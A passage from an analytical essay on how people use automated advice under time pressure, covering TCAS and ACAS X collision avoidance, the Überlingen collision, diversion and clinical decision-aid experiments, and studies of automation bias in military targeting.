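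*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, a British study by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), comes a little closer. Controllers thought aloud while watching two programs run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the routes of many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other traffic the program had treated as relevant, and Falcon's display also drew its plans. The controllers noticed that Hawk was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another when the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". They could not have seen that error from the instruction alone. Falcon's plans contained more information but took more effort to interpret.

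Even so, the controllers judged both programs mainly by how well they controlled traffic. Procter and colleagues report that a program can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust if its work falls short of their professional standards. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were observers who didn't have to accept or reject anything under time pressure.

### Would a good record be enough?

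Those judgements support the old argument that tested performance matters more than explanation. If a conflict tool had handled 100,000 varied conflicts and got ten wrong, a controller would learn more from that record than from a paragraph of reasons, without having to stop and read. A fluent explanation can even make bad advice persuasive. EASA also puts performance first, and Issue 02 calls explainability "impractical" without confidence in how a system performs. On this view, a buyer with a limited budget should spend it on tests.

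But such a record exists only for tasks that recur often, under similar conditions, with answers that someone can mark. Conflicts between airliners meet those criteria, but battle plans don't, and the Air Force's second DASH experiment (DASH-2) had about 20 problems. A record is also an average, so it can't show that one target's database entry is ten years old. Explanations also help developers improve performance. To find a change like the one that would have removed most of one DASH-2 tool's errors, developers have to discover why the plans are failing.

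The reply is strong for developers and investigators, who have time to study an explanation. For operators, it assumes that someone will read the explanation, know enough to see the mistake and be free to act on it. The bypassed alerts before Minab are a reason to doubt this. For a frequent task whose output a person can check at a glance, a long test record and a plain display are probably better than an elaborate explanation. For a rare decision that depends on old records and contested judgements, the display should include the age of the sources and the list of constraints even when time is short. If something has to be cut, it should first be a language model's written account of its own reasoning.

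## How is advice made usable when there are only seconds or minutes to act?

Airline pilots have no time to read more than a plain display when a collision-avoidance system alerts them, so they get little beyond that display and the system's long test record. How much a display can usefully contain depends on how long its user has and what else must happen in that time.

### The time budget as a sum

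Six steps have to fit into the time budget. The software computes its advice, and the user notices it, understands it, checks it, decides and carries it out:

*T* ≥ *t*(compute) + *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(check) + *t*(decide) + *t*(carry out).

Carrying out the advice often takes the longest, and physical limits usually determine how long. Checking the advice is the easiest step to skip, so people tend to drop it first when time is short.

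Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, and the crew must destroy it before it comes within 10 km. The missile will reach that distance in 67 seconds. An interceptor flying at 600 metres a second needs 17 seconds to get there, which leaves the crew 50 seconds for the other five steps. If the missile flew twice as fast, they would have only 17 seconds, a third as long.

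The first row below follows EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook on collision avoidance from the body that coordinates European air traffic. The other rows are invented examples of a plausible size.

| Decision | Time budget | Carrying it out | Left for the other steps | A check that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory | 15–35 s | 10–30 s of climbing or descending | 5 s | None |
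| Missile defence | 67 s | 17 s of interceptor flight | 50 s | A glance at a second sensor |
| Controller's conflict | 8 min | 4 min for the radio call and the turn | 4 min | Comparing the advice with the radar picture |
| Strike on a moving launcher | 15 min | 10 min of flight | 5 min | A second look from a drone |
| Diversion | 10 min | 1 min to set up the turn | 9 min | A three-minute call to the ground |
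| Satellite conjunction | 3 days | 1 day to prepare the burn and let the gap widen | 2 days | New tracking data |

Faster computing helps when computing takes up much of the available time, as it did for the battle managers in the Air Force's tests. It would do almost nothing for the pilot in the table's first row, whose system already recalculates every second. To help that pilot, designers have to shorten the human steps, which they do mostly by getting the work done before the emergency begins.

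### How TCAS advises a pilot

At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, the current version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed, and from these the number of seconds until the closest approach.

When the time to closest approach with another aircraft falls to a threshold between 48 and 20 seconds, a voice in the cockpit announces "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command, so they are already aware of the aircraft when the command arrives. On short and medium routes, crews hear a traffic advisory about once every 14 flights.

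If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. It compares a climb with a descent, picks the direction that gives more vertical distance, then the mildest command that gives enough distance. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. TCAS never recommends a turn, because it can't measure the direction of other aircraft accurately enough.

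The commands are few: "Climb", "Descend", "Level off", "Maintain vertical speed" and "Monitor vertical speed", plus stronger and reversed versions of the first two. The instruments show which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid, but not why.

An earlier command in this vocabulary, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the wording didn't make this clear, and some pilots climbed or descended faster. One study found 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The designers replaced the command with "Level off, level off".

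Pilots should start to respond to a TCAS command within 5 seconds, changing the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. If TCAS strengthens or reverses the command, they have 2.5 seconds and should use a third of *g*. A level aircraft might receive a command, 25 seconds before the closest approach, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds, at a quarter of *g*, the aircraft gains about 460 feet by the closest approach. If the pilot spends another 10 seconds checking, it gains about 210 feet.

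### How ACAS X works out its advice in advance

TCAS II follows rules that its designers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table of numbers that a computer calculated beforehand. The method is called dynamic programming. It needs a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of costs, with a very high cost for a collision and small ones for disturbing the crew or reversing a command. The computer then solves

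*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)].

Here *s* is a situation, such as two aircraft 300 feet apart in height and 20 seconds from closest approach. The action *a* is either a command or no command, *c* is its immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the situation will be *s*′ one second later. *V* is the lowest expected total cost from a given situation onward. The calculation can start at the closest approach, where the outcome is known, and work backwards one second at a time.

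In flight, ACAS X can't locate the other aircraft exactly, so it gives each possible situation a probability. It weights the costs in the table by those probabilities and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

If the penalty were 1,000,000 for a collision and 100 for a command, a command would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. The table also covers waiting. Issuing no command yet has the lowest penalty when the next second's measurement will probably show that the aircraft are safe.

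In a European simulation of 12 million flight hours, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 from TCAS II. The modelled risk of collision, as a share of the risk with no system, was 4.9% with TCAS II and between 3.7% and 4.2% with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa did worse in some conditions, such as encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet in which both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The models behind these figures leave out problems such as poor surveillance data.

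Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, though EUROCONTROL could not say a month later when the first equipped aircraft would fly. An engineer can read the rule behind a TCAS command. The reason for an ACAS X command is spread over thousands of costs and probabilities, which makes it harder to explain but no slower to use, since the pilot wouldn't have had time for the reason anyway. (Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks built for the drone version, ACAS Xu.)

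### Explanation before the flight

Pilots learn the reasoning behind collision avoidance advisories in training. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, sets out what they should be able to demonstrate that they understand. Advisories depend on the time to closest approach rather than distance, and the thresholds are larger at higher altitudes. These thresholds also differ from the separation that air traffic controllers keep, so a pilot can receive a command when a controller sees nothing wrong.

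Training matters even more because real commands are rare. On short and medium routes, one occurs about every 3,000 flights, so a pilot who makes 500 flights a year might get one every six years.

Pilots would have no good way to check a command even if they had time. According to EUROCONTROL, nobody in the cockpit can tell at the time whether a command is false. The traffic display can be wrong about another aircraft's direction by up to 30 degrees. Pilots looking out of the window may see a different aircraft from the one that set off the alarm, or see the right one just before its crew follows their own command. The rule is therefore to follow the command at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over the command.

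### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. The Tupolev's system commanded a climb and the Boeing's a descent, which would have moved the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed. But the controller, who did not know about the commands, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

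Much the same thing had happened 17 months earlier near Yaizu in Japan. A Boeing 747 crew descended on a controller's instruction despite a TCAS command to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed a TCAS command to descend. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. Both crews swerved at the last moment, and the violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747.

The Tupolev crew had seconds to choose between the controller's instruction and the TCAS command. Their trust in the controller, who could see the traffic on radar, was understandable. But a TCAS command is valid only if the other crew follows its own command, and the Boeing's crew were relying on a climb that the Tupolev never made. When one crew acts on its own judgement instead, the other crew's correct response can become dangerous.

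After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made explicit in its procedures that a pilot must follow the resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives the same instruction in its guidance. The pilot reports "TCAS RA", and from then on the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. If the controller still gives a conflicting instruction, the pilot replies "Unable, TCAS RA". The crew therefore no longer has to decide which instruction to follow in the few seconds available.

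Engineers also changed the collision-avoidance software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse a command that wasn't working, but not when the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's height as they climbed or descended together. EUROCONTROL counted eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision. The next version, 7.1, detects this pattern and reverses the command given to the crew that is obeying. To give the crew time to respond, it does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first command and at least 4 remain before the aircraft are closest. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all airliners until December 2015.

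### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace in the late 2010s. They found 1,176 first collision-avoidance commands to pilots that lasted at least 8 seconds, of which 1,032 called for a response they could judge. After 8 seconds, 38% of the aircraft had the right vertical speed, 24% had responded too weakly and 34% were classed as moving the opposite way.

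That last figure probably overstates how many pilots responded wrongly. Most of the commands were to level off, and over half of those went to aircraft climbing or descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute. A pilot who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react and then pulls at a quarter of *g* needs about 9 seconds to level off from that speed, so at 8 seconds the aircraft is still moving the wrong way even if the pilot has responded correctly. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, 17% of responses were opposite after 12 seconds.

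Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. By that measure, pilots followed 55% of the commands correctly after 8 seconds and 54% after 12. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Airline pilots did better than the crews of cargo, military and business aircraft.

The radar data updated only every 4 seconds, so the timing is rough. The study also did not examine why pilots failed to comply. The figures are several years old, although EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide still relies on them. IATA planned to add an indicator based on the second method to its airline data service in 2025, which should make newer figures possible.

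TCAS has short commands, decades of testing, trained users and a rule for settling disagreements, which is about as much as any advisory system could have in its favour. If compliance is still this low, designers of newer systems shouldn't assume that good advice and a clear display are enough to make users respond promptly.

### With minutes to spare, an answer or help with thinking?

A crew choosing a diversion airport have time to think, and software can help them in two ways. It can recommend an airport, or it can gather and highlight the facts and leave the crew to work out an answer. *LeRAAT* (2025) is an experimental system that makes recommendations. It links a language model to a flight simulator and a library of documents, and could suggest an airport that suits a particular failure and the weather. A crew would still have to read the advice and check that it was right.

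Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared recommending airports in an emergency with highlighting possible problems throughout the flight. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots each used one of four versions of a tool for choosing a diversion airport. The first showed only a map and a table of nearby airports, with their runways, weather and distance. The second ranked the airports when an emergency began and recommended up to three. The third gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems in yellow or red throughout the flight. The fourth showed the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

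All the pilots faced the same three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. In the third, which tested for over-reliance on the tool, Hamburg airport closed and the tool recommended Hanover. This looked sensible, but the tool did not take traffic into account, and the other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

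| Version | Over-reliant pilots | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

Pilots were more likely to fall into the trap with recommendations alone than with the plain table, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The evidence for a difference between the AI versions is much weaker. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which summarises the experiment, reports that continuous highlights led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but this is based on four pilots against six. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that big in the same direction would occur about 30% of the time. Pilots who asked what their company preferred also heard Hanover named, along with Berlin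 and Düsseldorf, so the tool was not the only thing pointing them to Hanover.

In the medical emergency, the most urgent scenario, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than pilots with the plain table. Pilots with both recommendations and continuous highlights decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference just misses the usual threshold for significance. The pilots' comments as they worked suggest a reason. Several of those with highlights had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they had done most of their thinking before the emergency began and took the tool's matching recommendation as confirmation. Pilots without highlights had to start checking the recommendation when it appeared.

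Highlights can also mislead. The tool marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway, but some who saw it in red shifted towards Hanover while saying the runway was fine.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool helped most by giving them a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. Even the plain version did this. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the tool's figures covered, such as whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve, while only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. A designer with room for one line of explanation should probably use it to explain what the figures cover.

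Emergency doctors face a similar problem. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, based on real records. A voice read out the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other treatment. They had no help in three cases. In three more, a screen collected the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same screen also showed recommendations about transfusion and brain surgery once the voice had finished. A quarter of those recommendations were deliberately wrong.

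The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both the information and the recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the information alone, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). Neither kind of help slowed the clinicians down.

Some of the apparent benefit of recommendations was probably luck. Results with recommendations did not differ significantly from those with information alone. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Accuracy was about the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong, which is odd if the advice was helping. When clinicians settled on their final answer before the voice had finished, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases with information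 alone, although the two screens were identical up to that point. A few clinicians corrected wrong answers after seeing a recommendation, which took those answers out of the 64% group and raised its accuracy, but there were only 16 such changes.

Both studies found the best results when people had organised information first and a recommendation later, but neither shows that this works better than good information alone. The order may need to change when time is very short. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people without medical training chose medicines under time pressure. Participants answered faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came before they had made up their own minds.

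A third design offers several options with the evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, GridOptions, in the control room of an electricity grid. Several options take longer to read than a single answer, so this design suits decisions people can make early. Air traffic planners, for example, can adjust the flow of flights up to seven days ahead, which leaves time to review the software's suggestions. Conflicts they prevent this way don't reach controllers, who may have only eight minutes to solve one.

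### When is a check worth the delay?

Once a recommendation is on the screen, the user still has to choose between acting on it and checking it first. A check pays if

*p* × *d* × *C* > *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check will find the error, *C* is the cost of acting on it, and *D* is the cost of the delay. With a 3% chance of error, a 50% chance of finding it and a cost of 100, a check is worth up to 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5 units of delay. If each minute of waiting costs half a unit, the user can afford three minutes.

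The 3% should describe the case at hand, not the system's average. For the satellite-picture detector described earlier, *p* was 76%, so checking one of its nominations would be worth 38 units. The user also has to know when a case is risky, and a well-calibrated confidence score can help with that.

The 50% figure depends on whether the check uses different evidence. At Minab, looking up the school again in the database that held the wrong entry would not have revealed the error, so *d* would have been zero and the check would have had no value.

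The rule also assumes that checking does no harm apart from the delay. But a check can make someone reject good advice. If *f* is the chance of that and *B* is the benefit lost, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *C* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* > *D*.

If 97% of recommendations are good, each worth 50, and a check wrongly rejects 2% of them, the second term is 0.97 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.97. The check is then worth only about half a unit of delay instead of 1.5. When most advice is right, even a low rate of wrong rejections can outweigh the benefit of catching bad advice.

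The harm from delay also rarely grows at a steady rate. In the Northfield example, calling the ground does almost no harm if the crew has ten minutes left, but with 40 seconds left the crew loses the option entirely. A user therefore needs to see the deadline on the screen as well as the advice. If the check will finish in time, the delay may do almost no harm, and even a small chance of error justifies it. The check must also leave enough time to act on an error, or *C* overstates the loss it can prevent.

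Checking a resolution advisory before following it is clearly not worth the delay. The pilot has almost no chance of recognising a false command, and at 1,500 feet per minute each second of delay takes 25 feet off the climb or descent. Checking is worthwhile before a strike on a building that will still be there next week, even if errors are rare, because delay often does little harm and an error can kill a great many people.

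*C* is the hardest number to defend because whoever sets it has to compare civilian deaths with lost military advantage on a single scale. The law of war also does not let such a calculation decide whether a target must be verified. As with the confidence threshold for firing, commanders, airlines and regulators have to do the calculation beforehand and turn the result into a short instruction, such as "follow the command" or "no strike on a fixed site without new pictures".

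A reviewer who has too little time to check every recommendation does best to start with the one that has the highest *p* × *d* × *C* per minute of checking. For example, five four-minute checks worth 3 units each should come before one 20-minute check worth 10 units, because together they give 15 units in the same time.

The formula undervalues some checks because it treats each recommendation separately. In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, for example, one program made most of its errors for a single reason. The first battle manager to catch one of those errors could have warned everyone else using the program, so that check would have been worth far more than stopping one bad plan.

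## Do people judge recommendations well under time pressure?

Checking a recommendation helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad, and crews in a hurry have made opposite mistakes in doing this. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Sailors in the control room mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards them. The captain, who had less than four minutes to decide, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

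The ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The US Navy's inquiry found that the equipment had worked, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. Aegis displayed correct measurements and people identified the aircraft, so the crew misread good data rather than refusing good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) overstate what the system did when they write, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

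Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. One battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software, so their automation bias came partly from their training.

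### Counting the right thing

Inquiries start from disasters, so they can't show how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice. An experiment can, if it measures how often people take advice that contradicts their first answer, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

Suppose one officer follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while another follows 40% and 10%. The first leans towards automation bias and the second towards algorithm aversion, but they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between the two rates is 30 points for both. Time pressure could raise or lower both rates together. It could also shrink the gap, which is worse because telling people to trust the software more or less can't restore their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

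Few experiments report both rates, and fewer still vary the time.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a few features, such as the shape of the tail, to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they identified ten aircraft in 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds they then heard from an adviser and could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

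In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer 23% of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident about AI.

But much of the advice was right, so switching wasn't a mistake in itself. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training", and the participants had no way of knowing that this adviser's answers were random.

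The experiment also provides limited evidence about time pressure, despite its 10- and 7-second limits. People switched 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds always came last and also hid more of the aircraft, so the time limit may have contributed little to the increase. The limit seems to have applied only to the first look at the aircraft, not to the time people spent considering the advice.

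In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets switched less often, at a reported rate of 0.065 against 0.116 for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (0.085) as for one still in testing (0.046), while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

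These rates are about half those in the paper's summary tables, which are 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for civilians. The researchers probably divided the switches for each kind of adviser by all the trials, instead of only the trials with that kind of adviser. That would explain why the civilians' rates for AI advisers (0.121) and human advisers (0.111) add up to 0.232, almost exactly their overall mean. If they did, cadets switched about 17% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 9% for the other. The comparisons still hold, because dividing by all the trials would roughly halve both rates in each one.

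More importantly, Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed the algorithm's wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

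The last row still includes trials in which the person's first answer was wrong and the adviser agreed with it. If people were right as often in these rounds as during practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 410 times among the civilians and 200 times among the cadets. The civilians switched to the wrong answer in 143 of those cases, roughly a third, and the cadets in 20, roughly a tenth.

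The cadets did better, but the reason is unclear. They were much better at the task to begin with, and adjusting statistically for practice scores may not remove that advantage. They also took the test three years after the civilians did, and all the cadets took it in one country and for course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but say they can't prove it.

Their finding on algorithm aversion is much weaker. They report that civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of civilian trials is too high for that. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, about 45% of them with an AI adviser, which makes about 1,580 trials. The analysis has 1,592,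 so it seems to include nearly every trial with an AI adviser. The advice would have been correct in about half of these, and the 718 trials counted as rejections would be about 90% of that half. In most of the 718, the participant's first answer was probably already correct and matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

### Soldiers with a copy of a targeting system

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), used more realistic software. Shereshevsky, who conducted it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers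 than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanatory features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further and says that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine. A reader commented under Schneier's post that the second experiment showed three items of source data with each strike. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a time limit, so the study is poor evidence of how people judge recommendations under time pressure.

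Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, and rightly complains that legal scholars often assume this bias without testing for it. However, a preference for human sources doesn't rule out automation bias. Suppose that only 40% of the proposed strikes were valid, and participants approved 70% of those from officers and 60% of those from software. They would prefer the officers' recommendations but still approve far too many of the software's. To test for automation bias, researchers need to know which strikes are valid and count how many invalid ones people approve.

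*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports an Australian experiment in which the decisions did have right answers. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger approached friendly soldiers, holding a rifle in some clips and a camera or phone in others, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The rules of engagement allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent.

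The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels no weight, and they warn against assuming the same would happen in battle. With 81 people, the study could have missed a small effect, and the labels only named objects and didn't recommend shooting. The result is still useful because the trainees had seconds to decide and a machine identifying objects for them, conditions that are expected to produce automation bias, yet they mostly relied on what they could see of the man with the rifle. An analyst looking at a grey rectangle in a satellite picture can't identify the object by eye in the same way.

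### What the clock itself changes

To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers have to give people the same task with and without it. The best example with experts comes from medicine. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds.

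The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

reliance = |*F* − *I*| ÷ (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|),

where *I* is the expert's independent estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a difference unlikely to be chance.

That is a modest increase, and some of it may not be reliance on the AI. The formula counts movement in any direction, so the expert in the example would still have scored 0.25 after moving away from the advice, to 10%. People's estimates of the same image also vary from one fortnight to the next, probably more so when they are rushed, and no group judged the images twice without AI to measure that variation. A separate analysis that accounted for direction also found that people gave the advice more weight under time pressure,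 so the effect is probably real but smaller than the measured increase.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the same data to see what the reliance did to accuracy. On average it helped:

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Expert with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

On average, hurried experts with the AI estimated the percentage of tumour cells more accurately than unhurried experts without it. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters which side of that threshold an estimate falls on. In 38 of 560 judgements, an expert who had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong one, while the AI's advice corrected an expert in only 29. AI advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still worsen the decisions that depend on them.

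Automation bias occurred equally often with the countdown (19 cases out of 280) and without it (19 cases). The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, at 28 points compared with 19. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

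Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a clearer effect in non-experts. They paid 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Each worker judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. In a third of the cases, the worker earned a bonus only by answering correctly within 30 seconds. Some workers saw only the AI's answer, others saw it with the influential words highlighted, and a third group also got a short written explanation from a language model.

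Haduong and Smith measured how workers responded to both good and bad advice. Under the time limit, workers who saw no explanation took good advice about as often as before but kept fewer of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Workers who saw explanations ignored more good advice and followed more bad advice, and the decline was significant for those with written explanations. The time limit therefore made them worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more trusting, and it removed the benefit that written explanations had brought without time pressure.

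Much of the damage was unnecessary, because the 30-second limit gave workers about as long as they took per review with no limit, yet they used only about 20 seconds. One worker said of the timed cases, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went ..." A visible countdown can evidently make people hurry more than the deadline requires. Users still need to know the deadline, but a plain "decide by 14:20" may do less harm than a bar that changes colour as it runs down.

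Earlier research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A study that compares trust in machines with trust in people will tend to find aversion to machines, while one that counts correct answers that people changed after bad advice can find only automation bias. But people also behaved differently across the studies, and the conditions they worked under explain much of that difference.

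High stakes made the Israeli participants warier of the software, but Johnson (2026) found the reverse in *Raising the Stakes*. With advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases, 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks. Half heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The rest heard that it was life-threatening and that they could earn, or lose, £4.50. The high-stakes group thought for longer and followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

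These results fit together if high stakes push people towards the mistake they would find easier to defend. An officer who doubts a strike can decline it, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. Johnson's participants had no such way out, because they had to call each creature either healthy or sick, and agreeing with the AI at least spread the blame. The captain of the Vincennes was in a different position again. A year earlier the crew of another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, had not fired on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and its missiles killed 37 of them. High stakes need not make anyone cautious if both choices can kill. (This is a conjecture, and Johnson's two groups rated the importance of their task the same, so the difference in stakes may not have felt very large.)

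Expertise mostly reduces reliance on AI. The more experienced pathologists relied on it less, as did those who were more confident in their own first estimates. This helps when the expert is right and the AI is wrong, but it can also lead experts to reject correct advice. The hotel-review workers couldn't do the task themselves, so they had little basis for questioning the advice. Expertise also has to match the task. The battle managers in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment were trained professionals, but many of them were planning with forces they had never used.

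The adviser's accuracy may matter most. In the aircraft and hotel-review experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an air force would knowingly accept in a system it bought. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research which found that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is to be expected, because if 97% of recommendations are valid, a reviewer sees about 32 valid ones for each invalid one, and after a few weeks, looking for the invalid one feels like wasted effort.

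Careful review can look like wasted effort if only correct decisions are counted. Suppose 30 of 1,000 strike recommendations are bad. A reviewer who approves everything is right 970 times. A reviewer who catches half of the bad ones but mistakenly rejects 2% of the good ones is right about 966 times, though the 15 bad strikes prevented may matter far more than the 19 good ones lost. A commander who scores reviewers by how often they are right, or how fast they work, will therefore unintentionally encourage automation bias.

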